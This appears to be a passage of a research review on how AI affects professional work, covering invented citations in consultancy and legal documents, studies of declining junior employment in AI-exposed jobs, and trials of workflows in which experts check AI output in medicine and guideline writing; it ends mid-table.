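Consultants' reports aren't usually signed under a court's rules, and the consequences of errors in them are commercial. In 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a colleague but outside that colleague's field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.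 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge knew the people in the field and recognised immediately that the book did not exist. Neither the consultants nor the officials who accepted the report had noticed, although any of them could have looked up the title. The recommendations stood even after some of their sources were removed, which suggests that those sources had done little to support them.

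These cases show how checking fails but not how often. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025 and has certainly grown since. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, so the total isn't a count of lawyers' mistakes. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so 500 could be one filing in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. A rising count could also mean that more lawyers use AI, or that judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for false citations.

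Invented citations are the easiest errors to catch. If a lawyer accepts a model's mistaken rating of a dangerous clause as harmless, there is no false reference for anyone to find. Errors of judgement are therefore probably underrepresented among known failures, relative to false references. Known successes are a selective sample too, because companies choose which ones to announce. OpenAI's mathematics release is unusual because readers know roughly how many problems the model attempted. Law firms and consultancies rarely publish anything comparable about their own work.

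## Employment data on junior and senior workers

Two thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews said they were hiring less because of AI, but managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Payroll records show who is employed, so they offer a better test of whether junior workers have lost the most. The best-known study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University. It was first released in August 2025, and the latest revision follows US workers up to June 2026.

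### Payroll records and exposure scores

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with data for every month since January 2021, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. For comparisons with the years before the pandemic, they used firms with data since January 2018. Fixing the set of firms keeps ADP's new clients from being counted as job growth, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

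To estimate which jobs AI could affect, the team used scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, at the same quality. A task counts fully if the model alone could save that much time, and half if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, would score 0.5.

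Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted the occupations by score into five groups with about the same number of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022 the most exposed group had 38.3% of the workers in the sample and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which the lab updates monthly. Software developers and customer-service workers are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are in one of the two least exposed.

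Lawyers have relatively low exposure scores for a job that people can do from home, although current models can do several of their tasks. Scores based on GPT-4's ratings may be out of date for such occupations. The results for the most exposed fifth therefore apply more to programmers and support staff than to law firms.

### A shortfall of 19% among the youngest

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this gap was 15%.

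Employment of young workers in the sample fell by only about 2%, even though the shortfall was 19%. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed fifths and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47. Someone who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer widens the shortfall both by lowering the first number and by raising the second. Young people still fared worse than older workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment of 35 to 40 year olds grew by 11%.

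Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49, it rose by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths, similar to the rise in less exposed occupations. The growth among experienced workers is one of the stronger arguments that AI caused the fall in junior employment, because lower demand for software or customer support should have affected them too. It isn't conclusive, because firms in a downturn often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and early-career workers depend most on hiring.

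Firms adjusted mainly by hiring less. Departures slowed among young workers across occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A team of ten junior analysts can shrink to eight within a year if two people leave or are promoted and nobody replaces them. Consistent with this, few companies told Anthropic that they had dismissed anyone because of AI.

The losses were also larger where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to measure how much of each occupation's AI use was automating and how much was complementary. Employment of 22 to 25 year olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations with an automating share one standard deviation above the average. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. A high complementary share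 made no clear difference for young workers, but was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers in their forties.

The choice of logs reversed Yin and Ogut's result but made little difference here. The first calculation used only consumer conversations. Adding business use and more recent months in a second calculation gave nearly the same result for automation.

The team also had a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate how much codified and tacit knowledge each of 7,514 job titles requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, which models learn easily from text. Older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how many graduates work in each occupation, the pattern for young people was no longer statistically significant, but the pattern for older workers remained.

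Pay has changed much less than employment. Under Autor and Thompson's model, if AI had mainly removed easy tasks, pay should have risen for those who remain. But among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both easy and hard tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that firms are slow to change salaries. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

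### How much of the gap remains after adjustment

AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, any of which might explain why they employ fewer young people. The researchers therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then repeated the comparison holding other characteristics constant. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with data since 2018.

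| Characteristics held constant | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Controlling for interest rates and remote work barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it. With all three held constant, the gap is 8 points, which could be due to chance. For firms with data since 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 5.1, which is even harder to distinguish from zero.

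Education makes such a difference because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If something unrelated to AI, such as schooling lost during the pandemic, had reduced hiring in all graduate professions, the most exposed fifth would look worse simply because it employs more graduates, and the smaller estimate would be the better one. But universities teach much of the codified knowledge that models reproduce, so firms may have stopped hiring graduates because of AI. Holding education constant would then remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the two figures as the ends of a range.

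In the same study, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, so education can't fully explain the decline. Among occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. Exposure scores are therefore a poor guide to which graduate professions are losing young workers.

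The evidence from comparisons within firms is weaker still. If young programmers work for struggling companies, their job losses may have nothing to do with AI, so the researchers also compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm. In the first version of the study, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 11% by this measure. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations. With the new data and the same rules for selecting firms, the fall is about 5% and could be due to chance. In the second most exposed fifth, employment fell by about 12%, which is harder to attribute to chance. But if exposure were the cause, the most exposed jobs should have lost more.

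The ADP sample may also be unrepresentative, because ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm and the sample contains too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed jobs growing much faster than the least exposed. Part of that difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. The payroll figures therefore probably describe young people in offices fairly well, but they exaggerate the change in the whole economy.

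Government records that cover nearly all employers also show a fall in employment among young workers. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used the Census Bureau's matched records of employers and employees to follow 22 to 24 year olds by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk. For example, a firm that hires 300 young workers a year when it employs 1,000, and 264 when it employs 880, has a hiring rate of 30% both times, despite 36 fewer openings. The records identify workers' industries but not their occupations, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed.

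### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, analysed 238 million US job advertisements. They think interest rates explain most of the pattern in the payroll data. Openings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest rise in interest rates in four decades and more than half a year before ChatGPT came out. Advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, whereas one would expect junior posts to fall faster if AI were replacing juniors.

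They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. In the first version of the Stanford study, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had occurred by June 2023. OpenAI had let other companies build ChatGPT's technology into their software only since March of that year, and the version with data protection for businesses came out in August. Model output at the time often included made-up facts, and fewer than one in ten large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

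Iscenko and Curto Millet add that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Firms could therefore treat all ages equally and still produce data in which only the youngest group shrinks.

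This is a serious objection to comparing age groups, but it explains the gap between occupations only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fell below the level firms needed to replace those who moved on. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work at more similar ages.

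The two teams interpret the same earlier research on interest rates differently. A 2020 study by Zens and colleagues measured how employment in each occupation responds when interest rates rise unexpectedly. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the study's occupation-level data in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* and found that jobs exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive and hardly exposed. But the data come from before 2020 and mostly capture how rate rises affect industries that make goods. They may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies, which had been able to raise money cheaply. Holding this measure of sensitivity constant in the payroll data therefore doesn't rule out interest rates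 as an explanation.

In the same reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that when they compared jobs within firms, the fall in young workers' employment became significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. This answers the objection that firms could not have reacted so fast, but it also means that the headline figure, which starts in November 2022, includes some losses that AI didn't cause.

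The timing since then fits the AI explanation better. The relative position of exposed young workers improved by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work continued during the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. If the fall had only been a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. Something lasting has probably changed for young workers, but AI isn't the only possible cause.

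Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline seemed to begin about six months before ChatGPT's release. He said, "I think it's more like remote work." The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, presumably because beginners are harder to train at a distance. A study cited in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* finds no significant link between AI exposure and the employment of 20- to 29-year-olds after accounting for remote work and the recession.

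Two studies used the same equation to estimate how AI exposure and remote work had each affected the share of juniors among new recruits, and they got opposite results. In 2026 Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and found that the effect of AI disappeared when both factors were in the equation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the ADP data, and the effect of remote work disappeared instead. They estimated that the share of juniors fell by an extra 1.5 percentage points between 2019 and 2025 for each standard deviation of AI exposure. But their estimate for 2018, years before ChatGPT, was already 0.6 points below 2019, so 2019 may just have been a good year for juniors in exposed jobs. The two teams also defined juniors differently, one by job title and the other by age.

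In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used US unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. Average AI exposure scores ranged from 0.07 in construction to 0.74 in computing. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

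They then tested interest rates directly. ChatGPT's release appears to have had a large effect if their calculation includes only exposure and the release date, but almost none once they let exposed occupations respond to interest rates. This is good evidence against dating AI's effect to November 2022, but weaker evidence against an effect that grew slowly, because interest rates rose and stayed high during the same years in which firms adopted AI. The data also end before firms began using agents much more.

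New graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to enter the jobs most exposed to AI, but this difference appeared before ChatGPT was released. They were similarly underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a generally poor market for graduates. Some results do point to AI. Before December 2022, graduates whose first job was highly exposed earned more than others with similar backgrounds, and about 70% of that advantage has since disappeared. However, the salaries are estimates from a machine-learning model, and graduates whose courses covered more of the exposed skills did slightly better after ChatGPT than those whose courses covered fewer.

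### Firms that adopted AI

An exposure score measures what AI could do in an occupation but not which firms use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compare firms instead in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used career profiles of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US firms, and classified a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. They found possible advertisements with a keyword search and used a language model to check them. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had placed such an advertisement. These adopters accounted for 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

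Until 2022, junior employment followed a similar trend at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters at the start of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than the trend at other firms would predict. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. "Junior" here refers to job level, as classified by the data company's algorithm, not to age. As in the payroll study, the decline came from reduced hiring and was largest in exposed occupations. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, which is the most direct evidence that firms reassigned the work.

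The timing is a problem for this study too, since few firms can have reorganised their work by early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. Managers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* did expect to reduce hiring more at entry level than above it. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that gave randomly chosen employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI can automate. The employers revised their beliefs and expected higher productivity and more training, but they did not change their hiring plans. If firms did cut jobs in anticipation of AI and overestimated it, junior hiring should recover.

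Firms that recruit AI specialists also differ from other firms. Many are large, and many probably hired too many people in 2021. Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to rule out these differences as the explanation by comparing firms within the same industry and by testing whether junior employment at adopting firms responds more strongly to interest rate changes. They found no sign that it does. But Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022 in the study's overall figures.

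A newer study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), addresses this objection better. It combines records of when firms adopted AI tools with purchasing cycles fixed beforehand. If a firm gets the tool earlier because its purchasing round came earlier, its hiring plans can't be the reason. The adopters hired fewer early-career workers from outside, but departures did not rise and internal transfers did not fall. Demand shifted from entry-level programming to people with advanced degrees, more industry experience or knowledge of the particular firm.

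This is probably the best evidence so far that AI itself has reduced junior hiring, at least in software. It also suggests that a firm can want fewer juniors even when a tool makes each one faster. But the study covers large firms, and the people they turned away may have found technical work at smaller ones.

### Evidence from Scandinavia

Sweden is useful for testing the interest-rate explanation because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, analysed 4.6 million advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site. Openings in exposed occupations fell by about 12% more than other openings after the rate rise. The further fall after ChatGPT's release was about 6% and could be due to chance. The Swedish advertisement data therefore support Iscenko and Curto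 Millet.

Swedish employers report all their employees every month, so Lodefalk and colleagues could compare jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same employers across the whole country. By early 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% among 22 to 25 year olds and about 4.9% among 26 to 30 year olds, compared with other jobs at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%. The researchers suggest that employers advertise about as many jobs as before but fill fewer of them with juniors. Parallel declines in advertisements are therefore compatible with a change in who gets hired, which weakens one of the strongest arguments against the payroll study.

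The Swedish figures call for some caution. The groups had already developed differently before ChatGPT, though the earlier trend for the youngest ran in the opposite direction. Swedish law also tends to protect employees with the longest service at a firm, which gives employers a reason to adjust staffing at the expense of newcomers. The average effect since ChatGPT is only about 1%, and nearly all of it appeared in 2024 and 2025. A study of Finland that used the same method found no effect on young workers.

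In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records of pay and employment. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, Humlum and Vestergaard found effects on earnings and hours so close to zero that even small changes are unlikely, and no change in job creation or losses at workplaces that adopted AI. Young people's employment had fallen in Denmark too, but the comparison between workplaces suggests that AI was not the cause. Frank and colleagues report that a second round of data gave the same result for earnings, even though nearly everyone at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use was using them.

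The earnings finding is consistent with the American studies, because it concerns people who already have a job, and their pay also changed little in the payroll data. The workplace finding contradicts those studies, at least for the early years of adoption. Danish employers who encourage chatbots may be doing something different from American firms that hire specialists to build AI into their operations. A firm doesn't need to reconsider how many juniors it recruits because an employee uses ChatGPT to write emails faster.

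### Fewer junior jobs without more unemployment

If AI were keeping young people out of professional jobs, one might expect graduate unemployment to rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in the summer of 2026, as the latest graduates entered the job market. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

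Unemployment among young graduates showed no significant increase, either over previous years or compared with older graduates and young people without a degree. The result was the same when the count included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, although this raised the rate by nearly two points. Across occupations, there was some evidence that unemployment was linked to remote work. These results are strong evidence against a sudden crisis but less informative about a gradual change, because ChatGPT was already available in most of the earlier summers, from 2022 to 2025. The survey also contains few people of any one age and occupation, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results were too noisy to be useful.

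Other unemployment figures also show little effect of AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that unemployment is rising in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than in the least exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. That conclusion depends on young people without degrees having little exposure to AI, but in the payroll data, exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers.

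Unemployment can stay low while the junior jobs in a profession disappear, because a law graduate who can't find a position may take a job in a shop. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports research that found entry into the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% among 22 to 25 year olds since 2022, without a visible wave of layoffs. The research is apparently a report by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. A second-hand account of work by an AI company deserves little weight by itself, but this pattern matches the payroll data.

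New firms may also have hired some of the people whom established firms no longer hire. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) cites research that found about 20% more start-ups in industries whose tasks are more exposed to AI. These firms would be missing from ADP's fixed sample. But the paper's own analysis of official data up to early 2026 finds that exposed industries neither created more jobs at new workplaces nor lost more at existing ones. So the start-ups have probably not yet replaced many junior jobs, and the losses among juniors are either too small to show up in an industry's total or offset by gains among seniors.

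The studies also differ in whom they count, and each method misses some people:

| Study | What it counts | Whom or what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees at ADP's long-standing clients | Jobs at new and very small firms |
| Tucker | Employees in government records, by industry | Differences between occupations in an industry |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Online profiles at firms that recruit AI specialists and at other firms | Firms whose staff use AI without a specialist |
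| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Online job advertisements | Who gets the job |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims and LinkedIn profiles | Graduates without a claim or a profile |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Swedish advertisements and employees | Which employers use AI |
| Fairlie and Wu | Survey answers from recent graduates | Graduates who took a job below their qualifications |

The evidence from job advertisements may also be changing. Iscenko and Curto Millet's data end in August 2025, when junior and senior openings had fallen together. *The Capability Transfer* cites more recent figures from the job site Indeed, where entry-level advertisements were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier and senior ones were 14.7% higher. If that continues, a general shortage of jobs will no longer explain young workers' difficulties. But these figures cover only one site and one year, and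 they could also reflect a change in which employers advertise there.

Indeed also reports that people with more than ten years' experience were the largest group applying for entry-level roles. A law firm that advertises a junior position may therefore hire someone who has already learned to check contracts elsewhere. The advertisement would count as a junior opening, and the new employee might count as a junior by job title, even though the firm had not hired a young worker.

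## Workflow designs that keep experts in the work

A firm that hires experienced people instead of beginners presumably wants staff who can check AI's work. But in most of the trials with doctors, those who saw a model's answer did no better than the model alone. Some researchers have therefore set in advance who does each step and in what order, then measured whether the results improve.

### Two separate opinions and a comparison

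Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tried to improve on Goh and colleagues' trial, in which doctors with GPT-4 barely outperformed doctors without it. They used the same cases and marking scheme but gave GPT-4 long instructions that made it work more like a colleague. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors, 39 of them still in specialist training, to one of two sequences.

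In one sequence, the doctor pasted the case into the AI, read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote an answer. In the other, the doctor first solved the case with the usual reference works, then pasted in both the case and the answer. The AI gave its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor then had to keep or revise the original answer.

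Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with the usual resources. The AI alone averaged 87% on a sample of 30 answers, a lead that could be due to chance. The trial therefore found no evidence that doctors with the AI did better than the AI alone, but these doctors came close to the model's score, while those in the earlier trial scored far below it.

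Everett and colleagues credit the design, but there are other possible reasons. One is that far more of these doctors had used generative AI before. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second, so their seven-point gain includes any improvement from thinking about the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have separated the two effects.

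The design's main weakness is anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion to pull later ones towards it. Everett and colleagues expected doctors to anchor on the AI, but found that the AI also anchored on the doctors, despite instructions to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. When the doctor went first, the AI's answer therefore partly repeated the doctor's own opinion while looking like independent confirmation.

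Software could prevent this by asking the AI for its answer in a separate session and hiding that answer until the doctor has committed to their own. Software should also enforce the steps, because six doctors in the trial departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by leaving out their own answer, and in 10% of the cases where the doctor went first, the AI never displayed the comparison.

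Whether doctors should see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own depends on what a hospital wants. Doctors who saw it first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, with a margin of error from 1 to 16. But if the AI always goes first, the hospital doesn't know what the doctor would have decided alone, so it can't tell whether the doctor contributes anything. Having the doctor decide first lets the hospital check this. In that order, reading the AI's opinion raised doctors' scores on those decisions in 52 cases, lowered them in 12 and made no difference in 83.

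*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that models build and test, gives as one condition for effective review that reviewers write down their judgement before they see the machine's, and that the organisation tracks how often the two differ. The organisation can then spot reviewers who never overrule a machine that is known to make mistakes, and so aren't really reviewing its work.

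### Sorting cases so that experts see the hard ones

An organisation can use AI to decide how much expert time each case gets. The largest test of this is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

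*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to this system or to the usual two readings. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

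| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. That implies about 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, so roughly one woman in eight got a second reading.

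The 12% reduction in interval cancers that headlines credited to AI could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new system was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most women without much harm, and weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous cancers from being missed.

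Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others would probably have appeared later, and finding those early may help. Some might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds should help to separate the two groups.

A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial didn't test leaving the low-risk women's scans to the AI alone. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. It also can't show whether the additional cancers were found because the AI sorted the scans or because it marked suspicious areas.

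Sorting can fail if the AI is confidently wrong, because an error it rates as low-risk gets the least attention. Systems differ in how well they indicate which of their answers are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. But to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

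A law firm could sort contracts in the same way, but it would learn much less about its mistakes. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent, and Swedish researchers could count such cases over two years. A dangerous clause that the AI rated harmless may never lead to a dispute. The firm would therefore need to give a second reading to a random sample of the contracts rated low-risk.

### Expert checks at chosen steps

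In longer pieces of work, someone has to decide which steps require an expert. Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) studied this in *GUIDE*, using a system that updates clinical guidelines on how doctors should treat a condition. Experts always take part in framing the question, judging the quality of the evidence and settling the recommendation. For most of the searching, screening and data extraction, two AI agents do the same work separately, and the software calls in an expert only when their results differ.

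Lin and colleagues tested the system on 12 questions about eye care that the British guideline body NICE had already answered. Each question took 162 minutes on average, including about 47 minutes of work by an expert. They then repeated the work with a single AI agent and no expert.

| Result | Full system | One AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies that it found and kept | 88.9% | 79.8% |
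| Kept studies that were relevant | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Agreement with NICE on the certainty of the evidence | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Draft recommendations that matched NICE's exactly | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The drop may not come only from losing the experts, because Lin and colleagues also removed the AI reviewer that compares the two agents and the AI assistant that carries out experts' instructions. Some of the benefit may come from having a second agent. Testing two agents without an expert would have shown how much.

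One kind of error suggests what the experts added. When a drug trial report contained the word "sealed", the single agent tended to conclude that the researchers had properly concealed which patients would get which treatment. Experts noticed that the report lacked the details needed to support that conclusion.

Checks triggered by disagreement can miss information that has been left out. In the eye-care test, all the remaining extraction errors were numbers the system had omitted, and because this caused no mismatch, nobody called an expert. Such omissions affected 2% of the data there, but 19% in a second test on 20 questions from cardiology and three other specialties. For a law firm, the equivalent would be two models both overlooking the same missing licence.

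Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to update a 2017 recommendation on lenses for cataract patients. Two senior specialists worked with GUIDE, while another group did the same job without it. The update took 192 minutes with GUIDE, including 65 minutes of the specialists' time. The other group took 23 days and spent 138 hours screening, extracting and assessing the studies. Fifteen outside eye specialists then rated the recommendations without knowing where they came from. Ten agreed with GUIDE's version, 11 with the one written without AI, and two with the original. Fifteen raters are too few to establish that the two new versions are equally good, but both changed the advice from recommending against the newer lenses to suggesting that doctors consider them.

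The specialists' most important contributions were early decisions about what the work should achieve. They added costs, which the AI had left out of the outcomes to consider. They also cut the results of its first search from 9,740 records to 1,111 by restricting it to randomised trials and reviews of trials.

The last step followed the design less closely. The design was supposed to reserve the discussion of benefits, costs and patients' wishes for experts, but GUIDE's panel consisted of the two specialists and several AI agents in assigned roles, including a committee chair and a virtual patient. The group without AI put its evidence to a committee of eight over three days. Some of the time saved therefore came from replacing people with AI agents in that discussion.

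### Writing down what experts know

Experts can also contribute before the work begins, by explaining what good work looks like so that a model can check for it. Goldfarb and colleagues did this for AI answers about the news. They asked senior experts to judge real AI answers and explain their judgements, then looked for criteria that recurred. A small team turned the criteria into written standards with examples. Other experts applied the standards to new answers, and where they kept disagreeing, the team rewrote the standard. The team then adjusted an AI judge until its labels matched the experts', after which the judge worked without them.

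The AI judge scored 0.79 at picking out bad sources, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two coding agents that wrote their own criteria, without the standards, scored 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison favours the standards, because those agents got no examples of experts' labels and only one chance to revise their work. Most of the team works for Forum AI, the company that builds these judges. Even with the standards, the judge's ratings of how well a whole answer was sourced correlated only loosely with the experts' ratings (0.37).

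Whether this gives experts continuing work or a one-time job depends on how fast their field changes. Goldfarb and colleagues needed several hundred hours of interviews across different fields, and they say each new field needs its own experts and standards. They also plan to replace about a third of the test questions over time. If laws, medical evidence or the news keep changing, experts will have regular work updating the standards. In a stable field, they may be paid once for knowledge that a company can then use indefinitely. Either way, few experts would be needed, because one set of standards can serve thousands of users.

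Written standards also simplify what experts know. When raters disagreed, Goldfarb and colleagues had a senior expert choose one label or a larger group vote. They accept that this hides cases in which reasonable experts differ. An AI judge built this way could give a firm verdict on a clause that two good lawyers disagree about.

### When a review is worth its cost

All of these designs rely on a person or a model catching errors, and a simple sum shows when that pays. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, o the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and L the cost of an error. The review is worth

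[e × c − (1 − e) × o] × L

per case, and it pays if this is more than the review costs.

Suppose an AI rates the risk of 1,000 contracts and gets 50 wrong, and each error costs $50,000. A lawyer reviews the ratings and corrects 60% of the errors, or 30, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct ratings, which creates 19 new errors. The firm ends up with 11 fewer errors, which saves $550 per contract before paying the lawyer. If the AI gets only 20 contracts wrong, the same lawyer corrects 12 errors and creates almost 20, so the firm loses $380 per contract before paying the lawyer. The table shows the results for these and other invented figures.

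| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Value of the review per case |
|---|---|---|---|
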